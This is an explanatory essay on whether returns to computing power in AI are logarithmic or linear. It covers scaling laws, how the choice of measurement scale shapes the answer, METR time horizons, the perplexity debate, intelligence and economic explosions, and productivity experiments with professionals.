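# Do AI capability and economic output scale with computing power, and what can macroeconomic data show?

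## What it means for returns to compute to be logarithmic or linear

Returns to compute are the gains from applying more computing power to artificial intelligence (AI). They can be gains in capability, meaning how well an AI system does cognitive tasks, or in economic output, meaning the goods and services an economy produces. AI developers commonly hold that capability grows with the logarithm of computing power, so each equal gain in capability requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. Some models of economic growth allow output to rise in direct proportion to computing power. These two views sound opposed, and judging whether AI could set off a runaway acceleration in technology or the economy requires working out how they fit together.

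Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, stated the developers' view in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly computing power and data. He also wrote that the socioeconomic value of linear increases in intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", and that he therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

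One claim links compute to capability and the other links capability to output, and either could hold without the other. If capability does grow with the logarithm of resources, it is still an open question whether the next step is worth ten times the resources of the last. Altman supports the claim about capability by pointing to scaling laws, which developers use to predict a model's performance from its size, data and compute. He offers no data for the claim about value and does not say what unit he would measure value in.

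Let capability be the logarithm of resources, I = log₁₀ R, and suppose first that value is only exponential in capability, V = 10^(kI) for some constant k. Then V = R^k. If k = 1, value is proportional to resources, even though capability is only logarithmic in them. If k = ½, a hundredfold increase in resources produces a tenfold increase in value. "Super-exponential" in its usual mathematical sense means eventually growing faster than every exponential, so on Altman's account value must eventually outgrow R^k for every k. His conclusion about investment requires much less, since value proportional to resources would be enough, provided that a unit of resources brings in more than it costs.

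### Compute and the shapes of returns

Compute is the usual shorthand for computing power. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations, or in operations per second when they describe chips. Training compute is used to create a model, and inference compute is used to run the finished model. Running a model for longer on a problem uses more inference compute. Developers also use compute for experiments, training small or trial models to find out which ideas are worth testing in a full-sized run.

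One use of compute can partly substitute for another. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. On the largest board, training with ten times as much compute let him use about a fifteenth as much during play with no loss of strength. An estimate of the returns to compute therefore means little unless we know which use of compute grew and how the others changed.

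Better software also gets more capability from each operation. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also includes improvements in chips, because it measures how much effective compute a developer's budget buys. If capability is logarithmic in effective compute, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises capability by the same amount as a tenfold larger budget. Altman's remaining observation, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, is about such gains in efficiency.

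Returns to compute are logarithmic when multiplying compute by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the result. They are linear when the result rises in proportion to compute. They follow a power law when multiplying compute by a fixed factor multiplies the result by a fixed factor, so that the result is proportional to C^α, where C is compute and α is a constant exponent. Linear returns are the special case α = 1. An exponent below 1 gives diminishing returns, which fall between the logarithmic and linear cases, and an exponent above 1 gives increasing returns. The numbers below are invented, and all three columns start from the same value.

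| Compute | Logarithmic (10 more per tenfold) | Power law (α = 0.5) | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 32 | 100 |
| 100 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 316 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 70 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |

Logarithmic returns have no ceiling. The column keeps rising as long as compute does, and it gains 10 points every year if compute grows tenfold every year. If compute instead grew by the same absolute amount each year, the yearly gain would shrink towards zero.

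Charts can make logarithmic returns look linear. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses the example of OpenAI's charts introducing its reasoning model o1. They plot accuracy on a mathematics competition against compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. A steady rise on such a chart means that compute must grow exponentially for accuracy to grow linearly.

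### Why the answer depends on the scale

The definitions above apply only if the result is a number. The chess rating system shows why this is a substantial assumption for capability.

The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the results of games between them. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) gives the formulas. Each player has a strength γ and an Elo rating of 400 × log₁₀ γ. A player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is that player's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A player with a 400-point lead is therefore ten times as strong as the opponent and has an expected score of 10/11, or about 91 percent. A player with an 800-point lead is 100 times as strong and has an expected score of about 99 percent.

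Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 400 points to a program's Elo rating. The returns are logarithmic in Elo, but they are linear in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, since ten times the compute brings ten times the odds. The share of points won against that opponent levels off as it approaches 100 percent. All three descriptions are correct for the same programs playing the same games.

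Measured slopes fall on both sides of 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. Jones found about 500 points per tenfold increase in training compute for Hex, which Neumann and Gros convert into an exponent of about 1.3, meaning that odds rise more than proportionally. They found an exponent of 0.55, or 220 points, for Connect Four and Pentago. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) puts the figure for computer chess at 242 points. Neumann and Gros could not explain why Hex differs, but they suggest that the type of game or the network design may be responsible. They also found that the trend in their games held only until the programs came close to perfect play.

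Jones gives a toy model of how the odds of winning might be linear in compute. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute then wins two thirds of the time, which is odds of 2 to 1 and roughly what he saw in Hex. We can extend his model by treating each number as the quality of an idea and assuming that higher numbers are exponentially rarer. The quality of a player's best idea then rises, on average, with the logarithm of its compute, while its odds of having the best idea are still linear in compute. Neither is obviously the right measure of the player's ability.

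In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes two difficulties in measuring intelligence. The first is that people disagree about what intelligence is. Some would test a broad range of capabilities, whereas the AI researcher François Chollet holds that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires capabilities. Even those who settle on capabilities would have to agree on how to weight them. The second difficulty is that even if everyone agreed on a single ranking of all AI systems, it would still be unclear what numbers to assign to them. A ranking shows which of two systems is more capable but not by how much, so the same history of progress can be linear on one fairly natural scale and exponential on another, or have increasing returns on one and diminishing returns on another.

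Seismologists report earthquakes on a logarithmic scale, where one extra unit of magnitude means about 32 times the energy. This isn't a problem, because energy is a physical quantity with its own unit, and anyone can convert a magnitude back to it. AI capability has no equivalent underlying quantity to which a score could be converted.

How quickly reliability seems to improve depends on how it is measured. If a system fails once in a hundred tasks, then once in a thousand, then once in ten thousand, its average run between failures grows tenfold each time, but its success rate rises only from 99 to 99.9 to 99.99 percent. Ord points out that the average run between failures could even go to infinity, while the success rate would only reach 100 percent. Fogelson and colleagues tie the choice of measure to what users want. They imagine two software engineers who work with AI coding agents.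 One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right within that interval, so improvement has an upper limit for this engineer. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks at a tolerable error rate, and keeps gaining from larger models.

The choice of measure also affects whether lagging developers appear to be catching up. Fogelson and colleagues prove that if two developers' effective compute grows exponentially at different rates, the gap between them eventually closes on any measure that has a ceiling but widens without end on a logarithmic one. When laggards seem to be catching up on a test, the reason may be that the test has a maximum score.

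In practice, researchers choose a scale for convenience. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, to put progress on a roughly linear scale. This is a reasonable way to look for a change in trend, but the line is straight partly because of the logarithm.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Pachocki treats it as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, the error that developers minimise in training. The two measures rank models in the same order, but loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the shape of returns depends on which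 one is used. If perplexity drops from 16 to 8 to 4, it falls first by 8 and then by 4, while loss falls by 1 bit each time.

Zvi Mowshowitz raises two other objections to the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. He argues that perplexity covers only pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text, and that differences in data and in how developers split text into pieces make scores hard to compare between companies. He notes that OpenAI's figures put GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together, although they are almost three years apart and most of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, because OpenAI tested on only a small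 amount of held-out text.

Mike Brock goes further in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) and rejects the whole exercise. Brock reads Altman's essay as plainly stating the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts, and replies that nobody has justified it. Brock cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence as a measurable capacity is just whatever the tests test. The objection is strong against the claim that "the intelligence of an AI model equals the log of the resources". It is much weaker against "Elo at Hex rises by 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute", which is definite, testable and true over the range that Jones examined. Getting from the Hex result to the general claim requires specifying the scale on which intelligence is measured.

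### Output as a yardstick

Output has a more natural unit than capability because goods can be added together. Two identical bakeries make twice as many loaves as one, and the number of loaves is a more natural measure of how much bread there is than its logarithm. Different goods can be added by weighting them by price, so a car counts as much as the bread people could buy for the same money. People can dispute these weights, but there is far less freedom in choosing them than in choosing a scale for capability.

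In Altman's pair of claims, the shape of the link from compute to capability and of the link from capability to value depends on the scale chosen for capability, but the overall relation between compute and value does not. Suppose again that tenfold compute adds 400 points to a program's Elo rating, and suppose that value rises tenfold with every 400 points. Capability is then logarithmic in compute, value is exponential in capability, and value is proportional to compute. If we measure capability by odds instead of Elo, both links become linear, and value is still proportional to compute. Any other renumbering that keeps the systems in the same order also leaves this relation unchanged.

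Economic data can therefore address only part of the dispute, by showing how much output rises with compute. Output also depends on factors other than the models' capability, such as how quickly firms adopt them and what else firms need to use them. If output responds weakly to compute, the models may have improved little, or they may have improved a great deal while other factors held output back.

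Developers' revenue is the most direct monetary measure. Fogelson and colleagues call it "a singularly important metric" of AI capabilities because, they argue, compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue keeps pace. But revenue is an imperfect guide to output. When prices fall quickly, users may get much more from AI while paying less for it. Revenue can also depend on a model's rank. The developer of the best model may win an entire contract even if the model's lead is tiny, and the gap in revenue will then be larger than the gap in capability.

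The standard measure of a whole economy's output is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Real GDP adjusts this for changes in prices, which is harder when products change quickly. To separate growth that comes from using more inputs from growth that comes from using them better, economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital and call the remainder the growth of total factor productivity (TFP). Suppose that real GDP grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent, and that capital earns a third of national income. The inputs then account for ⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × 1, or about 1.7 percentage points of growth, which leaves about 1.3 for TFP. Chips and data centres count as capital, so installing many of them can raise a country's GDP without raising its TFP. A rise in TFP would be better evidence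 that AI had made the rest of the economy more productive.

### Intelligence explosions and explosive growth

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow. Ord observes that the argument tacitly relies on repetition, with each machine building a better successor.

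Good's premises do not settle how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. A better designer may also face a harder design problem, in which case progress could continue without accelerating. Researchers now generally use "intelligence explosion" to mean self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving AI. This definition also depends on the choice of scale, since growth can be faster than exponential on one measure but not on that measure's logarithm. Many recent models avoid the problem by tracking computational efficiency, which does have a unit. Ord comments that these models describe an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, in which a fixed amount of compute does the work of more and more AI researchers, who need not be any cleverer.

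Logarithmic returns do not by definition rule out an intelligence explosion. The feedback depends on how much faster research goes when AI systems improve. If ten times the effective compute let AI do ten times as much useful research, the feedback would be the same even if someone recorded the tenfold increase as one step on a logarithmic scale.

Economists use "explosive growth" to mean economic output growing about ten times as fast as it does today, and they often set the threshold at 30 percent a year. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth and in less than three years at 30 percent.

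An intelligence explosion could happen without explosive economic growth. AI systems might become far better at designing AI systems while most of the economy still waited on construction, clinical trials, permits or care that people want from other people. Altman expected scientific progress to become much faster while some industries changed very little, and if those industries are large, they will limit overall growth. The acceleration might also stop early, after a great advance on a narrow range of tasks.

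Output could also grow explosively after AI systems stop improving, provided they can already do nearly all the work that people do, including running the factories that make chips and robots. More chips and robots would then mean more workers, who could build still more chips and robots. Explosive growth would depend on materials and energy allowing this cycle to run quickly enough.

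## Scaling curves and benchmarks: how capability changes with compute

To derive the scaling laws that Altman cites, researchers train many models of different sizes, fit curves to the results, and extend the curves to larger models. The best-established scaling laws predict loss, a language model's error in predicting text. The relation between loss and more useful abilities, such as fixing a software bug or proving a theorem, is much less regular.

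### The scaling law for prediction error

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published the first widely used law for language models, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss fell as a power law in training compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut it by about 11 percent. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted a formula with a floor:

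L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the error that would remain however good the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from the limited amount of training text.

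Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to balance model size against the amount of training text. With the best balance, increasing compute C shrinks both extra terms at the same rate, and the formula becomes L = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, so γ is about 0.15. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from the charts in Hoffmann's paper and found that the published estimates fitted it poorly. Their own estimates give a γ of about 0.18.

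With γ at 0.18, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. If this excess starts at 0.30, successive tenfold increases in compute reduce it to 0.20, 0.13 and 0.09. These reductions shrink, so loss falls more slowly than logarithmically with compute. But the reciprocal of the excess grows by about half with each tenfold increase, following a power law with no ceiling.

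Both papers are now mainly of historical interest as guides to building models. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most extra compute to train larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, and their Chinchilla model outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same compute. Developers now often train a smaller model on far more text than the Hoffmann formula recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. They also use a lot of compute after pretraining, which neither formula covers. Each formula describes only one set of software and data, and a better network design or cleaner text shifts the whole curve.

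### Exponential compute in five older fields

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, the source of the figure of 242 Elo points for computer chess, Thompson, Ge and Manso looked for the same pattern outside language modelling. Using historical records of computing power and performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, they estimated that computing power accounted for between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement, depending on the field. In all five, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains. They contrast this with economists' usual assumption that a power law relates inputs to outputs.

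The contrast is weaker than it looks because it depends on the units. In chess, a gain of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute means that the odds of winning follow a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.6. Success rates, such as the share of exploratory wells that find oil, cannot exceed 100%, so they must eventually flatten however fast the underlying method improves.

In weather forecasting, the pattern is harder to attribute to the choice of unit, since forecasters measure temperature errors in degrees, which nobody chose to make progress look linear. But the value of a forecast needn't be proportional to its accuracy. An airline or a farmer may gain little from most improvements and a lot from the one that makes a forecast good enough to act on. Thompson, Ge and Manso show that practitioners needed exponentially more compute to keep improving at their usual rate on the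 measures they cared about. This matters for budgets, but it doesn't show how much economic output each improvement was worth.

### How smooth gains produce sudden successes

If a model's odds of completing a task rise in proportion to its effective compute, a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time will succeed about 9 percent of the time with ten times the compute, 50 percent with a hundred times, 91 percent with a thousand times and 99 percent with ten thousand times. These points form an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The odds rise tenfold at every step, but someone who tries the task once with each model will probably see two or three failures followed by successes.

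Scores on whole tests follow a similar pattern, rising from near chance and levelling off near a maximum. Random guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Understanding AI lists scores of 32 percent for GPT-2, 44 percent for GPT-3, 86 percent for GPT-4 and 90 percent for GPT-4.1. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so the practical maximum is around 93 percent. GPT-4 was already close to that limit, so the small gain after it is not evidence that capability growth slowed.

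Across many tasks, the effect of more compute depends on how the tasks' difficulties are spread. On the curve above, a model that can solve one of a hundred equally hard problems would solve about nine after the next tenfold increase in compute, 50 after the second and 91 after the third. If the difficulties were instead spread evenly over six tenfold increases, the model would solve about 16 or 17 more problems after each one, with no sudden jump.

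A mathematics problem becomes a famous open problem only if mathematicians have tried and failed to solve it. An AI system somewhat weaker than the best mathematicians may therefore solve almost none of these problems, while a somewhat stronger one may solve many. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. On November 20, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge and the company's internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem.

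*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and, in October 2026, published results on 372. About 63 percent of these results were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases, so the model fully solved only about 6 percent of the problems it was given. If many of the remaining problems are only slightly harder, a modest further gain in capability would produce another large batch of solutions.

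A count like djbinder's is therefore poor evidence about whether AI progress accelerated. Steady logarithmic gains, or a decision by companies to use much more compute on mathematics, could have produced the same jump. For the same reason, a long run of failures before 2026 was poor evidence that progress was slow. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki associates the first groundbreaking results in mathematics with a log-perplexity (another name for loss) of about 0.76, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4. He identified this threshold in hindsight. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

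### Time horizons

Task length is a measure of capability with no built-in maximum. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits an S-curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent.

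METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can work by itself. It also does not mean that the agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

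Using an enlarged set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the longest horizon has doubled about every 197 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023. The first rate is growth of about 3.6 times a year, and the second is about 7 times a year.

The time horizon has no maximum in principle, but any set of tasks can measure it only up to some length, and the best models have since become too capable for the tasks to measure them reliably. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

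METR's time horizon trend is more trustworthy than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were less stable, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. The trend could still be biased if harder tasks went to more skilled people, because their recorded times would understate how hard those tasks are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

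Other critics object to the tasks themselves. *How to game the METR plot* complains that 14 tasks dominated discussion of AI in 2025, and notes that their topics are public, so a developer could train for them unintentionally. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Even if horizons double steadily on METR's tasks, they may be much shorter on other work, and perhaps grow at a different rate.

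If the horizon and compute both grow exponentially, the horizon is a power law in compute. For example, if training compute grows fourfold a year, a horizon that doubles every 197 days is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.9, and one that doubles every 131 days is proportional to compute raised to the power 1.4. If returns were logarithmic instead, each fourfold increase in compute would add the same number of minutes to the horizon, so each doubling would take longer than the last.

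A simple model that Ord proposed in 2025 suggests why this could happen. If an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, halving the risk doubles the agent's horizon. The risk could fall by a fixed fraction with each tenfold increase in compute, much as the loss above the floor does, and the horizon would then grow by a fixed multiple. The logarithm of the horizon would rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, so Altman's logarithm and METR's exponential are compatible.

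### What perplexity leaves out

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's case for perplexity as a shared measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he shares Mowshowitz's objection that loss reflects only pretraining and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

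Kaplan's charts show loss alongside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports these figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two companies measured loss on different text, so comparisons make sense only within each company.

| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
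| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also warns that if limits were based on loss, developers could easily make their loss look worse, because customers don't pay for low loss. The limit might lead companies to build smaller models with more reinforcement learning.

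The two measures diverged again in 2026, this time in the opposite direction. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, which come from the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The Epoch index showed no speed-up of that size.

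METR's researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a better-pretrained model need not gain equally when it reasons at length. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that this is only a hypothesis. The sharp fall in loss could also have happened without any contribution from AI systems doing research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research and spare compute all at once.

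### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

The arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, coincided with faster progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. This could mean better returns to compute or just more compute. Reinforcement learning started as a small share of developers' budgets, so they could increase spending on it tenfold several times without much affecting the total. As its share grows, each further tenfold increase becomes as expensive as a tenfold increase in pretraining.

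Company-level data fit a one-time change of this kind. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that progress on the index roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Neither company clearly sped up twice. Anthropic's acceleration may have been the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had earlier, though many people attribute it to coding agents helping with research.

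*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) directly measured the returns to reinforcement learning compute, using more than 400,000 hours of AI chip time. Performance followed an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and some training methods had higher ceilings than others. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate that a performance gain requiring 100 times as much inference compute would require about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. These estimates cover particular tasks and early reasoning models, so the slope may well have changed.

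Returns to inference compute can be better than logarithmic at first. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. Ten attempts give it a 1 percent chance of at least one success, a hundred give almost 10 percent, and a thousand give 63 percent. The chance is nearly proportional to compute until success becomes likely, and then it levels off. Repeated attempts help only if someone or something can identify a correct one. Mathematics is well suited to this method because a computer can check a formal proof.

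When problems vary in difficulty, the average gains from repeated attempts are spread over many attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) gave a model repeated attempts at a set of real software bugs. The model fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt each, and 56 percent in at least one of 250 attempts. The share fixed rose by roughly 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts, close to a logarithmic return over that range.

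Poor returns per operation limit progress only once the computation costs more than the result is worth, and it can cost far less. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result in OpenAI's October batch used $100 to $1,000 of compute. Even if the next result needed ten times as much, a company or university might gladly pay for it.

### Physical compute, effective compute and falling costs

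Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a fall of about 750-fold, which is much faster than the average.

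Prices fall because software improves, but also because chips improve, small models are trained on the outputs of larger ones, and competition lowers profit margins. The 13-fold figure applies only to performance levels that some model has already reached. Reaching a new level for the first time may cost as much as ever.

机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer. Several of these models were the most capable available when they appeared. Kaplan explains that most recent gains have come from better algorithms, so a model's training compute is now a much worse guide to its capability than its loss is. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and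 reinforcement learning use so much of it. A curve that relates capability to the compute used in a single training run leaves out most of that compute.

Researchers have tried to divide progress between physical compute and software. Epoch AI estimates the contribution of each by combining its index with records of training compute. For example, if physical compute grows fourfold a year and software becomes three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about 44 percent of that progress. If physical compute stopped growing and software kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at about 44 percent of its former speed.

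Whitfill and colleagues (2025) reject that conclusion in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They model the time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, and assume that algorithms improve because developers put more compute into research. Compute and the horizon have both grown at steady rates since 2019. In their model, this implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon eventually does too. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they find that a horizon of one month at 80 percent reliability could arrive seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

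Their split gives software no source of progress independent of compute, and they acknowledge that the model rules out an explosion driven by software alone. The model therefore can't be used as evidence against one. The supporting experiments are limited, and the result depends mostly on the assumption about where better algorithms come from. Someone who thinks AI researchers could replace additional compute as the source of better algorithms would start from a different equation, fit the same history and reach a different forecast.

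### Compute, data and software rose together

The same difficulty affects every long historical curve. Compute, training data and software efficiency have all grown roughly exponentially, so anything that rises steadily over time will correlate closely with the logarithm of each. Thompson, Ge and Manso estimate that compute explains up to 94 percent of improvement, but that figure may include gains from other sources. Chess programmers, for example, were finding better search methods in the same decades that their computers became faster.

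Controlled experiments avoid part of the problem. The researchers who derived the scaling laws trained many models with the same software and varied only model size, compute and the amount of training text, so their curves isolate what those inputs contribute. But they measured loss, and their models were far smaller than today's best. Extending the result to research ability relies on the relation between loss and capability, which is unstable.

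Even with perfect records, there may be no single correct way to divide credit for AI progress between software and hardware. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested past software improvements experimentally and found that some of the most important save more compute at larger scales. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has a modest advantage over its predecessor in small models and a very large one in big models. Part of its benefit appeared only because developers had the compute to use it, so that part can't be credited to software or hardware alone.

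*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that estimates of how fast software efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. The disagreement matters more for predicting an intelligence explosion than for ordinary forecasting. A forecaster who expects chips, data and software to keep growing together can extend the combined trend without knowing how much each contributes. But a software intelligence explosion would have to happen with a fixed stock of chips, and developers' stocks grew throughout the years these curves cover.

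## Experiments and company data: from capability to work done

A model that scores better on tests may not help people get proportionally more done. In two randomised experiments, professionals worked with models trained with different amounts of compute. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut their working time by roughly 6 to 12 percent. OpenAI's revenue, however, has grown about as fast as its computing capacity.

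### Randomised experiments with professionals

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. They did the first text without help. For the next five, each translator worked either with one of 13 language models, chosen at random, or without AI. Everyone earned $10 for the set, plus $2 for each translation that expert graders scored at least 6 out of 7.

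Translating a text took ten minutes without AI and about seven with it. Among translators who had AI, a tenfold increase in the model's training compute cut the time by a further 12.3 percent, raised grades by 0.25 points and raised earnings per minute by 16.1 percent. For the half of translators who had been slower on the first text, each tenfold increase cut the time by 21.1 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for the faster half.

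Merali's main estimates are straight lines against the logarithm of compute, with each tenfold increase in compute saving about 51 seconds per translation. Savings can't continue at that rate indefinitely, because after eight more tenfold increases a translation would take almost no time. Merali also fitted the logarithm of time, which gives a power law in which each tenfold increase cuts time by about 9 percent. At that rate, doubling a translator's speed takes about seven tenfold increases. The models spanned only a little over two tenfold increases in compute, which is too narrow a range to tell the two curves apart.

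A second paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) extended the design to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models. Their tasks took 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, analysing a statistical test and making presentation slides. Access to any model raised basic earnings per minute by 81 percent. Using a model released a year later cut task time by a further 8 percent.

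Merali estimates that a tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by about 6 percent, but the estimate is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31). The p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly a 16 percent reduction to a 6 percent increase. Merali nevertheless uses the estimate to divide the 8.3 percent yearly fall in time between compute and better algorithms. Training compute grew about sixfold a year, which would account for 4.8 percentage points, or 58 percent of the fall (the abstract gives 56).

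The interval is so wide that compute may have contributed nothing or everything. The 6 percent figure also comes from comparing models by compute alone. Larger models tend to be newer, so the figure probably includes some of the benefit of newer algorithms. Merali's projection that AI could raise US productivity by about 20 percent in a decade extends the yearly trend, not the compute estimate, so it assumes that algorithms also keep improving.

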